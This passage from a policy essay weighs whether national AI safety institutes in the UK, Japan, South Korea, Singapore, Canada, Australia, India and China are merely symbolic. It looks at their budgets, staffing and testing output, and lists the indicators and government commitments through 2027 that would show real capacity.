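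*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) proposes a single institute for the whole continent to test locally developed models and study regional risks. This would spare each country the cost of a separate testing team. It could also give African evaluators the means to run the tests they design, which Kenya seems to have lacked in the Network's joint exercises.

Specialisation is a strong defence against the charge of symbolism when an institute produces something in its chosen field. Singapore has done so with its language tests, and South Korea could if it published its Korean results. The institutes' methods also have to be compatible. A Korean safety score will help a Canadian official only if both countries agree on what counts as an unsafe answer. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) considers this compatibility an important measure of the Network's success.

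Advice can also be valuable without tests. A few good experts in a ministry can read a British report, explain whether it applies to the country's hospitals and stop the government from buying an unsuitable product. A state body may also know things that a developer does not. A government chemist with access to secret files can judge whether a model's answer about a nerve agent is dangerously accurate. But advice of this quality needs the same scarce experts as testing, and it has no effect unless somebody uses it.

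The last defence is that a government can quickly enlarge an existing institute after a shock. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues listed the British institute's funding as £100 million until 2030, but it now has £66 million a year and the promise of another £120 million. Japan's government provided ¥8.8 billion for its institute without having to design a new body.

However, the institutes have gained money and new duties faster than staff. Almost four months after the prime minister called for 200 staff, Japan's institute had hardly grown, and Australia proposed a much larger role for its institute without announcing more money. A small institute is a useful starting point for a government, but it cannot replace a trained team during the first weeks of a crisis.

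### Where the charge holds

The charge of symbolism is strongest against China's association when it is judged as a national institute, because its individual members, rather than the association, do the serious testing. India's institute also looks largely symbolic so far, since it has published no test results and nobody is known to have used its work. The Indian institute's partners may provide better evidence.

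Canada's institute pays for real research, so it would be unfair to call all of it symbolic, but its ability to examine a company is much less convincing. Japan's institute produced practical guides from the start but has only recently shown that it can test models. Australia's is too new to judge by its results, though its budget makes the government's ambitions hard to believe.

South Korea's and Singapore's institutes test models, so they are not fully symbolic, but they are weak because nobody has to act on their findings. France's may do better here if regulators use its tools. The EU AI Office has the power to make companies act, but has yet to show that it can use a technical evaluation to do so.

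### How to tell a symbolic body from a young one

In its first year, a serious institute may look much like a symbolic one, with a director, a website and a few agreements. An institute's staff can also change what it becomes. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes how technology company employees sometimes turn a symbolic commitment into a real practice. The director of South Korea's institute is trying something similar by asking the government for a sealed test facility.

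Spending is an early sign of whether an institute is more than symbolic. A government that wants tests will advertise for evaluators and buy computing, but if it mainly wants a presence abroad, it can manage with officials who write papers and attend meetings. An institute that does run tests should then produce results, and the time between a model's release and the institute's report should shorten. It would be especially good evidence that an institute does more than improve the government's image if it found a serious fault in a national company's model and the government published the finding or delayed a purchase.

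If a company refuses access and the institute says so publicly, parliament can decide whether to change the law. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether the institute asked.

Governments have already made promises that will provide some of this evidence:

- Japan planned for 60 staff in the fiscal year that ends in March 2027. The number of evaluators among them will matter more than the total, as will a regular budget once the ¥8.8 billion runs out.
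- South Korea's science ministry promised a safety plan in December 2026, which could add to the six evaluators.
- Canada's division of its new C$50 million will show how much it wants testers of its own.
- Australia expects to introduce its law in 2027. A larger budget for the institute would show that the government wants it to carry out the evaluations itself.
- France's roadmap runs until the end of 2027. By then, at least one regulator should be able to name a decision for which it used the shared tools.
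- India's partner cells have had more than a year since applications closed. A first test of a named chatbot in an Indian language would be a modest but convincing start.
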